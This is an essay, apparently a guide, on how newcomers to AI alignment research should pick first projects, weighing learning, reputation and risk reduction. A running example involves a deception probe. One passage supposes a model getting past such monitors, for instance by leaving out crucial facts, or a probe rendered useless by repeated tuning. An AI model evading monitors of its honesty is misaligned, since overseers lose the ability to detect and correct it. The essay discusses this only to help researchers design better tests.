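If the newcomer finds that the deception probe fails on a second model, and works out why, the project is still just as useful as training. Beginners often assume that nobody will value such a result, and Nanda sees them grasp at weak positive findings instead. He thinks well of people who publish careful negative results and poorly of those who exaggerate, so reporting the failure would do her little harm with an employer like him. It may hurt her more in academia, where, by his account, the pressure to publish discourages people from admitting the limits of their work. A negative result without the analysis is a weak signal anywhere, because a reader cannot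 tell whether the method failed or the newcomer made a mistake.

Replicating a paper trains a beginner better than it shows others what she can do. She can check her results against the published figures, so she finds mistakes quickly. Readers can make the same comparison to see that she executes well, but they learn little about whether she has ideas of her own. The Timaeus research lead recommends a sequence that addresses this. A beginner first implements a paper with a walkthrough, then implements a paper in her own area without one, and then tackles a small open problem. He emphasizes public write-ups only once she reaches the open problem. Project A follows the same order.

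A fashionable incremental paper can do more for a beginner's reputation than for her skills. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many simpler components, were for a time the most popular tool in interpretability. Many researchers published small improvements to them or applied them to one more task. Nanda now calls this a fad and includes some of his own papers in the criticism. A beginner who joined in could expect interested readers and a clear template to follow. She would practise running experiments but not choosing a question, because she would be working on one that was already popular. The paper could also soon lose its value as a signal. Nanda says fads in the field last a year or so, so someone who starts late may finish after employers have moved on.

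The opposite problem arises when she makes a small contribution to a large team's paper. She may learn to find her way around a big codebase and coordinate with colleagues, two skills that the MATS interviewees said applicants lack. But a reader who sees her name in the middle of a long list can't tell what she did. She can partly fix this by describing her contribution. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda said that a sentence explaining how someone helped with a paper often interests him more than the name of their lab. A reference from a colleague on the team would help more.

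### Safe questions and closed doors

If a newcomer chooses projects for how they will look, she has a reason to avoid any question that might not yield a publishable answer in three months. She will prefer familiar methods and topics that reviewers already like. She would not pick Project C, since a stranger would find its essay hard to assess even if it were good. If most beginners reason this way, the field gets many small papers on a few popular subjects. They may also keep the habit after they no longer need it, which is the kind of drift Kulveit worried about.

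Proponents usually reply that an unknown researcher has to choose projects that show others what she can do. Nanda receives more email than he can answer and wants people to open with the most impressive facts about themselves. He tells anyone looking for a mentor to prioritise public output. Even the programmes that provide mentors and references ask for evidence first. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) describes a 22-hour application to MATS, which required two references. A newcomer who spends her first three months on an ambitious question and has nothing to show for it may not get a second chance to work on one.

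That is a good reason to have some signal, but little reason to make every project as impressive as possible. Suppose one public project raises her chance of finding a mentor from 5% to 30%, and a second raises it only to 35%. After the first, she could take on a riskier question. But these figures are hypothetical, and returns may not diminish this way when places are scarce. If programmes simply take the strongest 4% of applicants, every additional paper by a rival raises the standard she has to meet. Beginners could then all publish more without improving their chances overall, which makes the worry about safe questions more serious.

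Some ways to stand out have little competition. A then-employee of METR, which tests the capabilities of AI systems, wrote that they would happily have hired a 19-year-old who sent in a good solution to one of its challenges. As far as they could remember, nobody had told them of an attempt. The Timaeus research lead suggests picking a small open problem that matches the interests of a group one would like to join, then sending the group the results and asking for feedback. He thinks that simply doing this puts a person well above the average candidate, and if no job follows, she still has the project. Members of an alignment group can also judge a result on detecting deception by whether it helps their work, while a faster training method from Project B would mainly show them that she is a good engineer.

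## The case for aiming at risk reduction from the first project

A beginner who extends a published paper or takes a problem from a mentor can learn a lot, and produce work they can show others, without deciding what is worth working on. Some people in the field think making that decision is the most important skill. They want newcomers to think about the alignment problem itself from the start, and to choose even a first project based on how it could reduce risk.

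### Choosing problems as a skill

Advocates of this approach mainly argue that people learn to choose problems by choosing them. Someone who runs other people's experiments for two years gets practice at running experiments but little at choosing problems. When she has to pick a problem herself, perhaps as a project leader, she is still nearly a beginner at it, and her choice commits other people's time as well as her own.

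Much of the value of research also comes from the choice of question. Ngo steers beginners towards empirical work, yet he writes that asking the right question is often more important than getting concrete results. His example is game theory, where asking for the best strategy in a formal two-player game was already a large part of inventing the subject. In alignment, few people are available to choose questions. A participant in a 2024 online discussion guessed that between 100 and 1,000 people in the world studied the insides of machine-learning models as their day job. A question in that area goes unanswered until one of them takes it up.

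Nanda also values this skill, but he tells beginners to leave it until later because the feedback is slow. Slow feedback can equally be a reason to start early. If someone has 60 months of work ahead of her and needs three months to find out whether a problem was a good choice, she has 20 chances to practice choosing. If other people choose for her in the first year, she has 16. She would lose little debugging practice by choosing for herself, since she has to write and debug code for her own problem too.

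This arithmetic is weak because it counts all 20 chances equally. Her first four choices may teach her less than four later ones would, because a beginner finds it harder to tell why a project failed. She can also use Olah's exercises to get some practice at choosing problems without running a project. Nobody who makes the argument compares researchers who chose their own first problems with similar people who did not.

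### Working on an agenda without knowing why

Akash (2022) makes a more modest complaint in *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into*. The sixth trap is working on a senior researcher's research agenda without understanding how it would help solve alignment as a whole. Akash's examples are Circuits, an attempt to find the small algorithms inside neural networks, and infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent should reason when it cannot describe its world exactly.

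Akash gives two reasons why this is a trap. The newcomer doesn't develop her own view of the alignment problem, and her research becomes harder because she doesn't know what constraints a solution has to meet. Suppose a mentor gives her Project A, the deception probe, and tells her only to make the probe more accurate. She might spend three months raising its accuracy on simple falsehoods by two percentage points. If she knew that the probe was meant to catch a system trying to mislead its overseers, she would ask whether it still works on a model that has a reason to evade it.

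The suggested remedy is to try to solve the whole alignment problem, alone or with a few friends. One person proposes a solution, the others look for a way it would fail, someone patches it, and the others attack the patched version. Akash calls the branching record of these moves an "alignment game tree". The solutions will probably be bad, but the participants can notice which barriers every proposal runs into and which tools they have.

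In an afternoon's play, the newcomer might propose attaching the deception probe to a powerful model and retraining the model whenever the probe detects a lie. A friend objects that retraining may teach the model to mislead people in ways the probe misses. They agree to use the probe only as an alarm and never in training. The friend then says that the developers want to release their model and will keep adjusting it until the alarm stops, which has much the same effect as retraining it against the probe. The newcomer suggests keeping a second probe secret for a final check. Her friend answers that both probes learned from plain false statements, so a model might get past them by leaving out a crucial fact. The newcomer now has a reason to choose the version of Project A that tests the probe on misleading omissions, rather than trying the probe on another model.

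Ngo warns that junior conceptual work is useless until it ends in code or proofs, which limits how long she should play. His main exception is threat modelling (working out how AI could cause a catastrophe), though he finds most of that too vague as well. He says senior researchers may be able to think mainly about high-level solutions because they have intuitions from hands-on work. But he also tells people to look hard for the core intuition that would make a research direction succeed, which he regards as conceptual work that guides their own research rather than an output in itself. The game tree fits that description if an experiment follows it. If she kept extending the tree for three months, as she might in Project C, she would be doing what Ngo warns against.

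A commenter on Akash's post argued that useful innovations in new fields have come from people with a wide and deep education, and from fragmented research in which nobody necessarily had the ultimate goal in mind. Since nobody is close to solving alignment, the commenter added, advice based on what current researchers do might only produce more people like them. This is a good reason for a field to tolerate projects with no clear link to its goal, but it is less useful to an individual, who still has to pick one project and cannot tell in advance which unlikely line of work will turn out to matter.

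### A believable story of impact

*11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* (Orpheus16 and danesherbs, 2023) lists questions from Dane Sherburn's time as a MATS fellow that he uses to compare projects. He first asks whether he can tell himself a believable story in which the project reduces existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's future. He says it is even better to have a rough numerical model of how many "microdooms" the project would avert, where a microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of such a catastrophe.

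A reader asked for an example of a believable story, and nobody in the thread supplied one. The newcomer could try to write one for Project A, with invented probabilities. She thinks her result has a 50% chance of being correct. If it is, there is a 5% chance that someone who builds or tests AI systems takes notice, a 10% chance that this person then changes a decision, and a 1% chance that the decision affects a system capable of catastrophe. In that case the change lowers the risk by one part in a thousand. Multiplying these gives

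0.5 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000000025,

or 0.025 microdooms. Another reader of the list recalled an estimate that averting one microdoom was worth about $1 million. By that standard her project would be worth $25,000, which might well cover three months of her living costs.

She should not put much faith in the total. If the last two figures are both off by a factor of ten in the same direction, the project could be worth as little as $250 or as much as $2.5 million. The same reader doubted that a solo project would ever avert a whole microdoom and suggested counting in nanodooms, which are a thousand times smaller. The exercise is more useful for finding weak steps. The 5% chance that anyone relevant notices is partly under her control, and she could raise it by asking a team that tests models which result would change its practice.

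Sherburn's other questions would also suit someone who cared only about learning. He asks whether he will get feedback within the first day or week, whether a mentor could give meaningful guidance, and whether he can use an existing model instead of training one, which may make experiments 10 to 100 times faster. He also asks whether any result he can imagine would change his mind. Project C does badly by these standards, even though it is the most directly connected to alignment. Project B, the work on training efficiency, gets quick feedback but has no obvious path to impact. It also raises Sherburn's question of whether a project could increase the risk by making AI more capable.

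### The difficult core

TsviBT, a researcher who has spent about a decade on what he considers the hard part of alignment, asks much more of newcomers. He wrote *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* for people who want to work out how to design an AGI that does what humans would want. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) He thinks this is probably harder than anything humanity has ever done, and that nobody is close to knowing how to go about it. He doesn't especially encourage people to try, because he thinks stopping research that makes AI more capable is more important.

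Those who do try cannot learn from the literature what to work on, he says, because the field never worked out how to state the important problems or how to choose between them. A newcomer has to begin by noticing where she already defers to other people. Deferring on background assumptions is the most dangerous, since they can determine what she investigates for years. For example, she might assume without noticing that any dangerous AI will resemble today's language models.

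Like Akash, TsviBT wants newcomers to propose solutions and break them. He calls this the Builder/Breaker game and thinks people should play it five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. They might break five existing proposals, do something else for a while, then come up with one or two of their own and break those too. He recommends that beginners mainly attack complete designs for a safe AGI, because people who work only on components don't learn about "shell games". In a shell game, every part of a proposal can look sound because its designer expects another part to deal with the hard problem. For example, the builder of a deception probe may assume that somebody has a plan for a model that turns out to be deceptive, while the people making that plan assume that the probe works.

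When a proposal fails, he wants people to make a bold generalisation, such as that no proposal can work without a certain feature, and then argue against it. This partly answers Nanda's point about slow feedback, because finding a fatal flaw in a proposal on paper may take a day, so a newcomer can quickly discover that an approach is hopeless. But she is relying on her own judgement, and she can be as wrong about why a proposal fails as about why it would work. An experiment can show that she is wrong even when she and her friends all agree.

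TsviBT acknowledges that he offers the advice without evidence, and he does not know how much his mentoring has helped. He also warns that people who follow it get less funding, mentorship and collaboration, because others find it hard to recognise progress on the problems he considers most important. He suggests doing some more recognisable work alongside and keeping the option to leave. He would rather someone openly decided not to accept these disadvantages than took a loosely related job and persuaded themselves that it addressed the hard part.

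A newcomer could accept most of this and still choose Project A. TsviBT thinks that current alignment research mostly isn't building towards an understanding of how to align an AGI, but that some of it makes the dangers easier for other people to see. He thinks really good work of this kind may be worth more than alignment research because it helps slow capabilities development. If he is right, a clear demonstration that a deception probe fails could reduce risk more than another theoretical proposal.

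### Paying newcomers to start afresh

Few beginners can afford to spend years on a problem that nobody will pay them to study. In discussions with staff at MATS and others, TsviBT has argued that funders should pay promising newcomers to investigate alignment from scratch for one to four years. In one version, a newcomer who wants to think about the problem for three years receives a year's salary, with a possible renewal after a review. He would fund this by moving a lot of money away from existing lines of research. He admits it is expensive but considers it the obvious way to test whether someone can contribute, because neither the field nor the newcomer can tell beforehand.

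He had previously suggested a less demanding route, telling about ten people to take some job and spend five hours a week working on alignment from first principles. This may have worked for a few who later became researchers at MIRI, an institute known for theoretical work on alignment. He guesses that most people who try it adopt the opinions of their workplace or run out of energy for independent thinking.

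MATS staff were sympathetic to funding exploration but doubted that no-questions-asked stipends would be enough, because newcomers would also need mentors, useful feedback and colleagues. One of them said the proposal sounded much like funding exploratory doctorates, which can offer three to five years of support and considerable freedom. TsviBT answered that students would have to ignore the opinions of almost everyone around them, including their supervisors, because no journal or conference could judge work on the core problems.

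The AI company Conjecture tested a related idea with Refine, an incubator for people who wanted to develop their own approaches to alignment. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* argues, as part of the case for the programme, that newcomers who start alone get hardly any feedback, which makes it hard to stay motivated or keep their work relevant to the core problem. After one cohort, the organisers announced in Conjecture's *What I learned running Refine* that they planned no more, because fully pursuing the programme's aim would take more effort and MATS was already doing well at expanding conceptual research.

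Refine is weak evidence against TsviBT's proposal, because it was much shorter than the one to four years he has in mind. One participant in the discussion with MATS thought Refine had been more successful than its organiser believed, and expected very few people to find a new direction even in a perfectly run programme. A funder might therefore pay for many years of salaries before learning whether the idea works. The organisers of AFFINE have tried something much cheaper, an intensive retreat on the fundamental difficulties of alignment. *AFFINE a retrospective* describes participants teaching one another, consulting mentors about research methods and arguing at whiteboards. A retreat like this gives newcomers some of the critical discussion they lack when working alone, but not years of salary.

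### If everyone trains on tractable problems

Beginners may crowd onto a few popular subjects whether they choose projects for how they will look or for what they will learn. If they all pick problems with quick experiments and available mentors, the field's effort gathers on problems that make good exercises. TsviBT compares this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight, where the light is good, instead of where they were dropped.

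Replicating a paper teaches a newcomer just as much if 50 other beginners are replicating it too, so if she chooses a project by what she will learn, she has no reason to avoid crowded problems and may not notice which ones are neglected. But her direct impact, *D*, falls as a problem gets crowded, because someone else would soon have found the same result. Choosing by *D* will therefore tend to move her towards neglected problems.

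Funders can add to the effect. When MATS interviewed 31 people in the field in 2024, funders of independent researchers said they had plenty of talented applicants. They wanted more proposals within a few promising existing directions and fewer speculative new agendas. One participant in the discussion that followed worried that shared incentives and measures of success would make everyone fail in the same way.

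How serious this is depends on what people do after their first projects. Suppose 90 of 100 newcomers start on popular training problems and the other ten on neglected ones. If half of the 90 later move to neglected problems, 55 people end up working on those problems. If only one in ten moves, 19 do. The aggregate argument is strong in the second case and weak in the first.

Neglected problems may also be neglected for good reason. Without mentors or workable methods, 50 beginners might achieve no more than five. Another participant in the 2024 discussion replied to TsviBT that no topic is under the streetlight until someone builds a streetlight there, and that the most useful research often begins with someone trying something simple and getting an odd result. Experienced researchers also disagree about which questions are neglected. Ngo recommends work on debate, in which AI systems argue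 against each other to help a human judge. A reader of his advice answered that the world will have plenty of debate schemes and too few principled arguments for when people can trust them. A beginner who wants to work on a neglected problem has to take a side in such disputes before she knows much about either position.

### Scope, scholarship and getting started

Advice to face the hard problem first can also stop people from doing anything. In *rant on LW culture about how to do research*, a newcomer who posts as loppukilpailija describes the effect of ideas common on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this debate takes place. One is the boast of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that he worked things out without any input. Another is the complaint that safety researchers choose easy problems that guarantee a paper over hard ones. Loppukilpailija took these ideas to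 mean that one should sit down and think about how to align a superintelligence. The result was either no work or work only slightly connected to the risk.

Loppukilpailija thinks such ideas discourage people from reading earlier work, choosing manageable projects, using experiments and learning from simplified versions of a problem. After joining an alignment programme, they saw that researchers did all of these things and made gradual improvements. They stress that they are describing how the ideas affected them, not what the original writers meant. TsviBT tells newcomers to study what others have learned, and complains that researchers fail to build on one another's work. But he also recommends reading some of Yudkowsky's writing and then not much more, which leaves a beginner poorly equipped to know whether someone has already shown that her proposal fails.

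One commenter accepted loppukilpailija's points but wanted to keep part of the opposing view, and asked how people could test the hard part first. Another replied that experiments are not always possible, and that switching to a problem that allows them does not solve the original one. A well-scoped project can address both concerns if it tests something a larger plan depends on. The experiment on misleading omissions is small enough for a beginner, and a bad result would count against every plan that relies on similar probes.

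Even a sensible search for such a project can go on too long. Akash warns that people who insist on a complete story of impact before acting may end up doing nothing, and that new researchers can overcorrect for any of the seven traps. Nanda has the same worry about beginners who hold out for the best project, and tells them not to stress about having the perfect idea. In a comment on *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, the recent graduate who asked him how long to spend choosing an agenda called this period "Stage 0", as if it had to come before everything else.

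Sherburn's last heuristic suggests a way to avoid that. He asks how easily he could leave a project if it went badly or he found something better. If the newcomer can drop Project A after two weeks and keep her code, she can start with a merely plausible story of impact and revise it as she learns more.

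## When learning becomes an excuse, and how to tell

If the newcomer picks Project A because it might lower risk, she can ask after two weeks whether her explanation of how it would do so still looks plausible, but if she picks it for what it will teach her, she often has nothing similar to check. Several writers accept that beginners should mostly be learning, but think learning is a good reason for a project only when the learner can say what she is trying to learn and why.

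### Proxy goals

The second trap in *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* is pursuing proxy goals, which are intermediate aims that can take the place of the real one. For example, someone who wants to reduce existential risk decides that she needs to know machine learning. She starts a project that will last three months or more, and after a while she is just learning machine learning without working toward her original goal.

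Akash sees nothing wrong with the proxy goal itself. The trouble is that people in this position don't know which part of the alignment problem they hope to solve with machine learning, which skills that part requires, how long to spend, or what else they should be learning. They also haven't decided what evidence would make them stop. "I'm getting better at machine learning" doesn't settle any of these questions. A more specific goal would settle most of them, such as "I need to be able to retrain a small language model by March, because I want to test whether a deception probe still works after retraining."

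The seventh trap is a version of the same mistake. Some newcomers try to finish entire reading lists in mathematics and computer science, or pursue further degrees, which usually takes years. Akash advises them to learn linear algebra, multivariable differential calculus, probability and basic machine learning very well, and to pick up the rest as their alignment work requires it. He claims that people can get near the frontier of alignment knowledge in six months to a year, but gives no evidence for this.

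People can spend too long studying even a relevant subject. In *reflections on my first year of ai safety research*, a newcomer describes studying linear algebra and finding it useful later for interpretability. In retrospect, though, the textbook was far more rigorous and time-consuming than the work required. Someone who had first listed the techniques she wanted to use could have stopped reading sooner.

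### Turner's attempt to catch up

Alex Turner finished a doctorate on AI alignment in 2022 and published a list of mistakes he had made during it. One was trying to catch up with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris, established alignment researchers who seemed to know a great deal about many sciences. He studied analysis, geometry and topology, partly out of curiosity and partly because he felt he owed a debt until he knew as much as they did. He saw the mistake by the summer of 2021 and thinks he could have caught it in 2018 if he had been more honest with himself. A list of prerequisites always gave him an obvious next step, and without one he would have felt adrift.

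Turner avoided a harder task in a similar way. In 2019 another researcher suggested that he put together an end-to-end picture of the alignment problem. He told himself it made more sense to keep reading papers and refine his views gradually. He now calls this a rationalisation, because nobody ever feels ready for that exercise. He kept proving theorems in areas he knew well, and he thinks he should have left those areas much earlier.

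One of the three people Turner had tried to match replied with some regret about having studied a lot of science mainly because it was exciting. This researcher guessed that spending the same hours on applied mathematics and computer science would have been more useful. Turner had been measuring himself against knowledge that this researcher did not consider the best preparation for alignment research.

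His account is one person's hindsight, and some readers disputed it. One thought most of the supposed mistakes were normal stages of a doctorate, and that catching up with productive people is a good way for a beginner to find out what the field knows. That reader worried that newcomers would take the list as advice to do the opposite. Turner is proud of having learned so much mathematics. He has a low opinion of his theorems about why AI systems might seek power, but another commenter disagreed, having often used them to explain the risk to machine-learning researchers. Turner may therefore have overestimated how much the detour set him back. His description of why it was comfortable is more useful to a newcomer, who could be comfortable for the same reason.

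### Critch's warning

In 2018 Andrew Critch, who researches existential risk from AI, warned against telling everyone who cares about safety to go into capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems better at what they do. His main fear was that they would feel pressure to pretend, to themselves or to others, that their work was relevant to safety. AI companies would then be full of people known to be concerned about safety, and outsiders would wrongly assume that somebody was dealing with the problem. He worried less that these people would speed up AI slightly or fail to change their employers' culture.

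Critch had seen this among environmentalists who study the roots of an arbitrary tree species and tell themselves they are working on climate change. When he asks how the research will help, some say they are not sure but it seems relevant somehow. Others reply that X might help with Y, which might help with Z, and that defending the relevance of their work is not their job. He contrasts them with climate scientists who seem to have estimated their own chance of finding a bacterium that could safely remove excess carbon from the atmosphere. He doesn't object to paying people to study obscure roots, as long as everyone agrees that the money is for intellectual freedom and development.

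He explicitly exempts very junior researchers who use general AI research to improve their skills until they can contribute to safety. Early in a doctorate, he says, they should not worry about whether they are contributing, and the chance that a project will help them personally understand AI safety is reason enough to choose it. Once they can produce work that other safety researchers would find insightful, they should start thinking about its effects on society.

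Critch later followed his own advice when he reviewed areas of AI research for people who wanted to work on existential safety. He judged how much they would learn from working in an area separately from how much its results would help. For example, he thought research on making models work well on unfamiliar data had high educational value, although its results would mostly let companies deploy AI a bit earlier.

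Critch and Akash warn about different ways of misdescribing a project. In Project B, the newcomer might say that cheaper training will let safety researchers run more experiments. If she has never asked a safety researcher whether the cost of training holds them back, this is the kind of rationalisation Critch had in mind. She could instead say that she is doing the project to build her own skills. Critch would then have no complaint if it really helped her understand safety, but Akash's warning would still apply if she did not know what she was building those skills for.

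One reader objected to Critch's remark that early researchers should be in "consume" mode more than "produce" mode. The reader had seen people who absorbed large amounts of material as students get completely lost when they had to find a new problem. Critch partly allows for this by saying that producing things of little value to others can be a way of learning.

### Why the excuse is hard to refute

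Suppose the newcomer spends three months on Project B and then says she learned a lot. Almost any demanding project teaches something, so she can find an example. If she has not used the new skill yet, she can say she will need it later. Failure does not prove her wrong either, because even a failed project can be good training, as Nanda's post-mortems are meant to ensure.

A researcher's own report that she learned a lot is weak evidence that her project taught her a skill she needs for alignment work. Suppose she starts with even odds that it will. If 95% of people say they learned a lot after a project that taught them such a skill, and 95% say so after one that didn't, her saying so leaves the odds even. Now suppose she wrote down in advance that by week ten she should be able to find the cause of an unstable training run within a day. If 80% of people who had learned the skill could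 do this, but only 20% of the others, succeeding would raise the odds to four to one and failing would lower them to one to four.

The percentages are invented, but the effect does not depend on the exact figures. She learns something from a test only if people who lack the skill are more likely to fail it. She also has to choose the test before she starts, because afterwards she could pick whichever ability happened to improve and decide it was the one she had wanted.

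### When the training project makes AI more capable

The newcomer could also do harm by succeeding at Project B. Cheaper training would help companies whose systems might be dangerous, so the project's direct impact *D* may be negative. What she learns would then have to outweigh that harm and still leave Project B more valuable than Project A.

For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered well informed whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take roles that advance capabilities. Eleven replied, and they disagreed sharply. One thought the harm of bringing AGI closer completely outweighs benefits such as a better understanding of current research. Another thought a junior person's new skills would probably do more good than her capabilities work would do harm, even on fairly pessimistic assumptions about such work.

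A third respondent estimated the size of one person's contribution. About 6,000 authors attended the NeurIPS conference in 2021, so an extra researcher would have increased that group by one part in 6,000. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, three months of the newcomer's work would make future AI systems arrive about 22 minutes sooner. But another respondent said that the field's talent is extremely concentrated and that top researchers and engineers contribute a large share of its progress single-handedly. The average would then be a poor estimate of her effect if she succeeds. Suppose the effective computation behind the leading models grows fourfold each year, and she finds a way to save 1% of computation that every developer adopts. That saving equals about two and a half days of growth, more than 150 times the first estimate.

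Much therefore depends on what kind of models her team trains. One of 80,000 Hours' respondents advised people to avoid publicly disclosed work on likely bottlenecks to AGI, even if they would learn a lot, unless it clearly benefits alignment or they take careful precautions. The respondent's main example was finding more efficient ways to train large models that understand the world, including by improving the rule that adjusts their parameters. Project B fits this description closely if its benchmark uses large language models. The same respondent thought most academic machine learning did not fit it, and told students not to worry because very few student projects end up mattering. The newcomer is as inexperienced as a student, but this reassurance applies less to her because she would be improving the current best version of a strong team's code.

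80,000 Hours makes a similar distinction for jobs in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). It thinks avoiding work that mainly speeds up progress towards transformative AI is a reasonable rule of thumb, but that other effects can sometimes outweigh the harm. It expects building ever larger models to speed up progress most, and adapting finished models to particular uses to speed it up less. It also rejects the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. A person who gets an offer is probably better at the job than the next candidate, so if the work is harmful, she will probably do more harm.

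Some people think she could avoid the problem by keeping her results to herself. In an online discussion of capabilities research, one participant recommended trying to beat the record on a benchmark of Atari games, because people learn much more from testing their own ideas than from reading about past results. The participant argued that a beginner who held back for fear of speeding up AI would learn much less and delay AI hardly at all, and that a beginner who did discover something worrying could choose not to publish it. Another participant agreed about not publishing, but pointed out that people can also gain experience by reproducing existing results and checking how robust they are. In Project B, the newcomer could not keep a discovery secret, because her task is to submit improvements to the team. If she worked alone and kept her results secret, she would have less to show an employer.

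Choosing a project labelled "safety" does not remove the risk either. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* observes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which many people consider an alignment technique, was a breakthrough for marketable chatbots. It adds that developers could use interpretability insights to make models more efficient. Project A is unlikely to help them much, because the newcomer would mostly test a known probe on existing models. Conversely, a reader of Critch's warning argued that teaching AI human values may require systems that learn from far fewer examples, although research on that looks like capabilities work. The newcomer therefore has to consider what people could do with her particular result.

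### Five questions to answer before starting

The complaints about proxy goals and false relevance suggest a short test. Before starting a project for what it will teach her, the newcomer should be able to do the following:

1. Name the skill narrowly enough that someone else could check whether she has it.
2. Say which later work on AI risk needs that skill.
3. Find the most relevant alignment project that would teach it equally well, and explain why she is not doing that one.
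4. Set an end date.
5. Write down what result would show that she has not learned it.

Most of this list comes from Akash's complaints. The third item applies when a less relevant project would teach her nothing extra. One respondent to 80,000 Hours told students to pick whatever project teaches them most, and added that an alignment project is more likely to teach them about alignment.

Both projects would pass with the answers in the table. The answers for Project B are for a newcomer who wants to join an alignment team that trains models to have known hidden aims, so that researchers can test whether their detection methods find those aims.

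| Question | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Rebuilding a published experiment and telling a failed method from a bug | Changing a large shared training codebase to a standard that experienced engineers accept |
| Later work | Testing whether lie-detection methods hold up on new models | Running training for the alignment team |
| Closest alternative | A one-week replication, which would not include extending the result | The same engineering work on an alignment team, but none has offered her a place |
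| End date | Week 4 for the replication, week 12 for the extension | Week 12, when she applies to the alignment team |
| Sign of failure | In week 4 her accuracy differs from the published figure and she cannot explain why | In week 10 reviewers still return her changes for the faults they found in week 2 |

Project B passes because the newcomer has a use for the skill and cannot currently learn it as well on an alignment project. Project A would not teach her to work in a codebase that many people share, and Nanda's team often turns people down for poor engineering. She would also have to be satisfied that the work does little harm. That would be easier if the benchmark used small image classifiers and the team's savings came from tricks that work only for that task.

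She could do the same work in Project B and fail the test. Suppose she joins because she wants to "get good at machine-learning engineering", which she assumes will be useful for alignment one day. She has not looked for an alignment team, and she plans to stay as long as she is improving. After three months she gets more responsibility and a better offer, and has no particular reason to leave. One of 80,000 Hours' respondents described people who stay in comfortable capabilities jobs, keep getting promoted and never get around to the most important safety work. An end date would give her an occasion to decide whether to return to alignment, though it would not guarantee that she does.

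Project A can fail too. If she matches the published accuracy in week 4 and then spends eight weeks running the probe on one model after another, she will have a longer results section but little further practice at telling a failed method from a bug. The project's obvious relevance to alignment might make this harder to notice.

A clever person can write plausible answers to all five questions for almost any project. She can guard against this by showing her answers to someone who works on alignment and has no stake in her choice, and by asking that person to suggest an alternative for the third question. Passing shows only that she has a definite learning goal, not that Project B is the better choice. None of the sources for these questions offers evidence that people who answer them go on to do better research.

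### The defence of broad training

Akash recognises that people can overdo this advice, for example by never making time to learn relevant mathematics. A newcomer who demanded a precise later use for every chapter she read would learn very little. The questions make more sense for a project of several months than for a weekend exercise, where she would lose only two days if she were wrong.

Guy Raveh, commenting on *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into*, credited innovations in new fields to widely educated people without a distant goal in mind. He also objected to the warning against long degrees, pointing out that many researchers who have made important contributions to alignment have doctorates. His examples count against the idea that years of study usually ruin a person for alignment work, but they don't show that the degrees caused the contributions, since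 people who are good at research are also more likely to take a doctorate. Another commenter replied that two years of preparation is a large part of the time left if AGI might arrive in two or three years.

Geoffrey Miller added that some people come to alignment after successful careers in other fields. He thought they might be less likely to defer to authority or adopt an agenda they don't understand, and could bring perspectives the field lacks. He also admitted to falling into the trap of believing that alignment researchers would progress five times faster if only they understood his favourite subject.

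A respondent to 80,000 Hours offered a better argument for breadth. Several years earlier, most people in AI safety had considered mechanistic interpretability peripheral, but many later saw it as a valuable long-term bet. The respondent expected the same to happen with subjects that now look like capabilities research, such as systems that keep learning after training, and recommended that people concerned about AI risk build skills across a wide range of them. If everyone had to name an existing alignment project that needed their skill, nobody would be ready when a new subject became important.

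The second question can allow for this. A newcomer who studies continual learning could answer that future systems will probably change after their developers test them, and that someone will have to work out how to keep them safe. This is a guess about the future of the field, but others can argue with it, and she can drop it if developers go in another direction. The test would still exclude someone whose curiosity leads to a use that nobody could have predicted.

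It is unclear how much the field would lose by discouraging such people. A reader of Critch's warning applied the 80/20 rule twice, without data on any actual field, and guessed that about 4% of a field's members both choose their work strategically and make important advances, and that they produce about 64% of the progress. The other 36% would come from everyone else, so the reader favoured letting the field grow and accepting that most people in it will not be strategic. If the figures are right, funders have a reason to support some people who cannot say what their training is for. Even then, a newcomer has little reason to become one of them, because the 36% is spread over 96% of the field.

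## How mentors choose and supervise first projects

A newcomer who shows her plan to an experienced alignment researcher benefits from judgement she hasn't yet developed, and a mentor can give her much more of this help. If the mentor picks an important problem and checks her work every week, she can spend her 500 hours learning to run experiments and may still produce results that are useful to someone. This depends on what the mentor wants from her and how good the mentor's judgement is.

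### What Perez looks for in collaborators

Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, works with newcomers through MATS and another fellowship programme. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, he lists what his strong collaborators tend to do well, with a rough weight for each item. The list is for highly experimental work on language models, excluding interpretability.

| What Perez looks for | Weight | An example of doing it well |
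|---|---|---|
| Implementing ideas quickly | 45% | She and Perez discuss an idea one day, and she tells him the next day whether it worked |
| Getting things to work | 25% | She finds out why a method is failing and fixes it |
| Day-to-day direction | 10% | She proposes the next week's steps and he has little to add |
| High-level direction | 10% | She spots an important question and builds a working prototype |
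| Clear communication | 5% | He understands her plots and messages with few follow-up questions |
| Other qualities | 5% | She takes feedback well and helps her teammates |

Execution accounts for 70 points and direction for 20. Someone with full marks for direction and half marks for execution would get 55 of those 90 points, while someone with the opposite profile would get 80. Perez gives execution even more weight when a junior collaborator's first project is one he scoped himself, because he often sets the direction, but he doesn't say how much more.

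Perez's execution score partly reflects judgement, because he counts choosing good next steps between weekly meetings as part of getting things to work. Even a junior collaborator therefore makes many small decisions about what to try. He thinks most people can become good at most of the skills on his list in 6 to 18 months of deliberate practice. His main evidence is that he himself was still bad at implementing ideas quickly about six months after he started doing research.

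### How Perez chooses projects

In *How I select alignment research projects*, Perez describes two ways of choosing a project. He either works top-down, starting from a problem and looking for an approach that would make progress on it, or bottom-up, pursuing something that seems to work while he figures out which problem it would help with. He once wondered how language models would respond to questions about their own situation, such as whether someone was testing them. He tried a few and got interesting answers, which gave him a way into a subject other researchers already thought important. After a day or so of experiments like this, he writes up the results and the motivation, sends them to colleagues, and uses their reactions to decide whether to continue.

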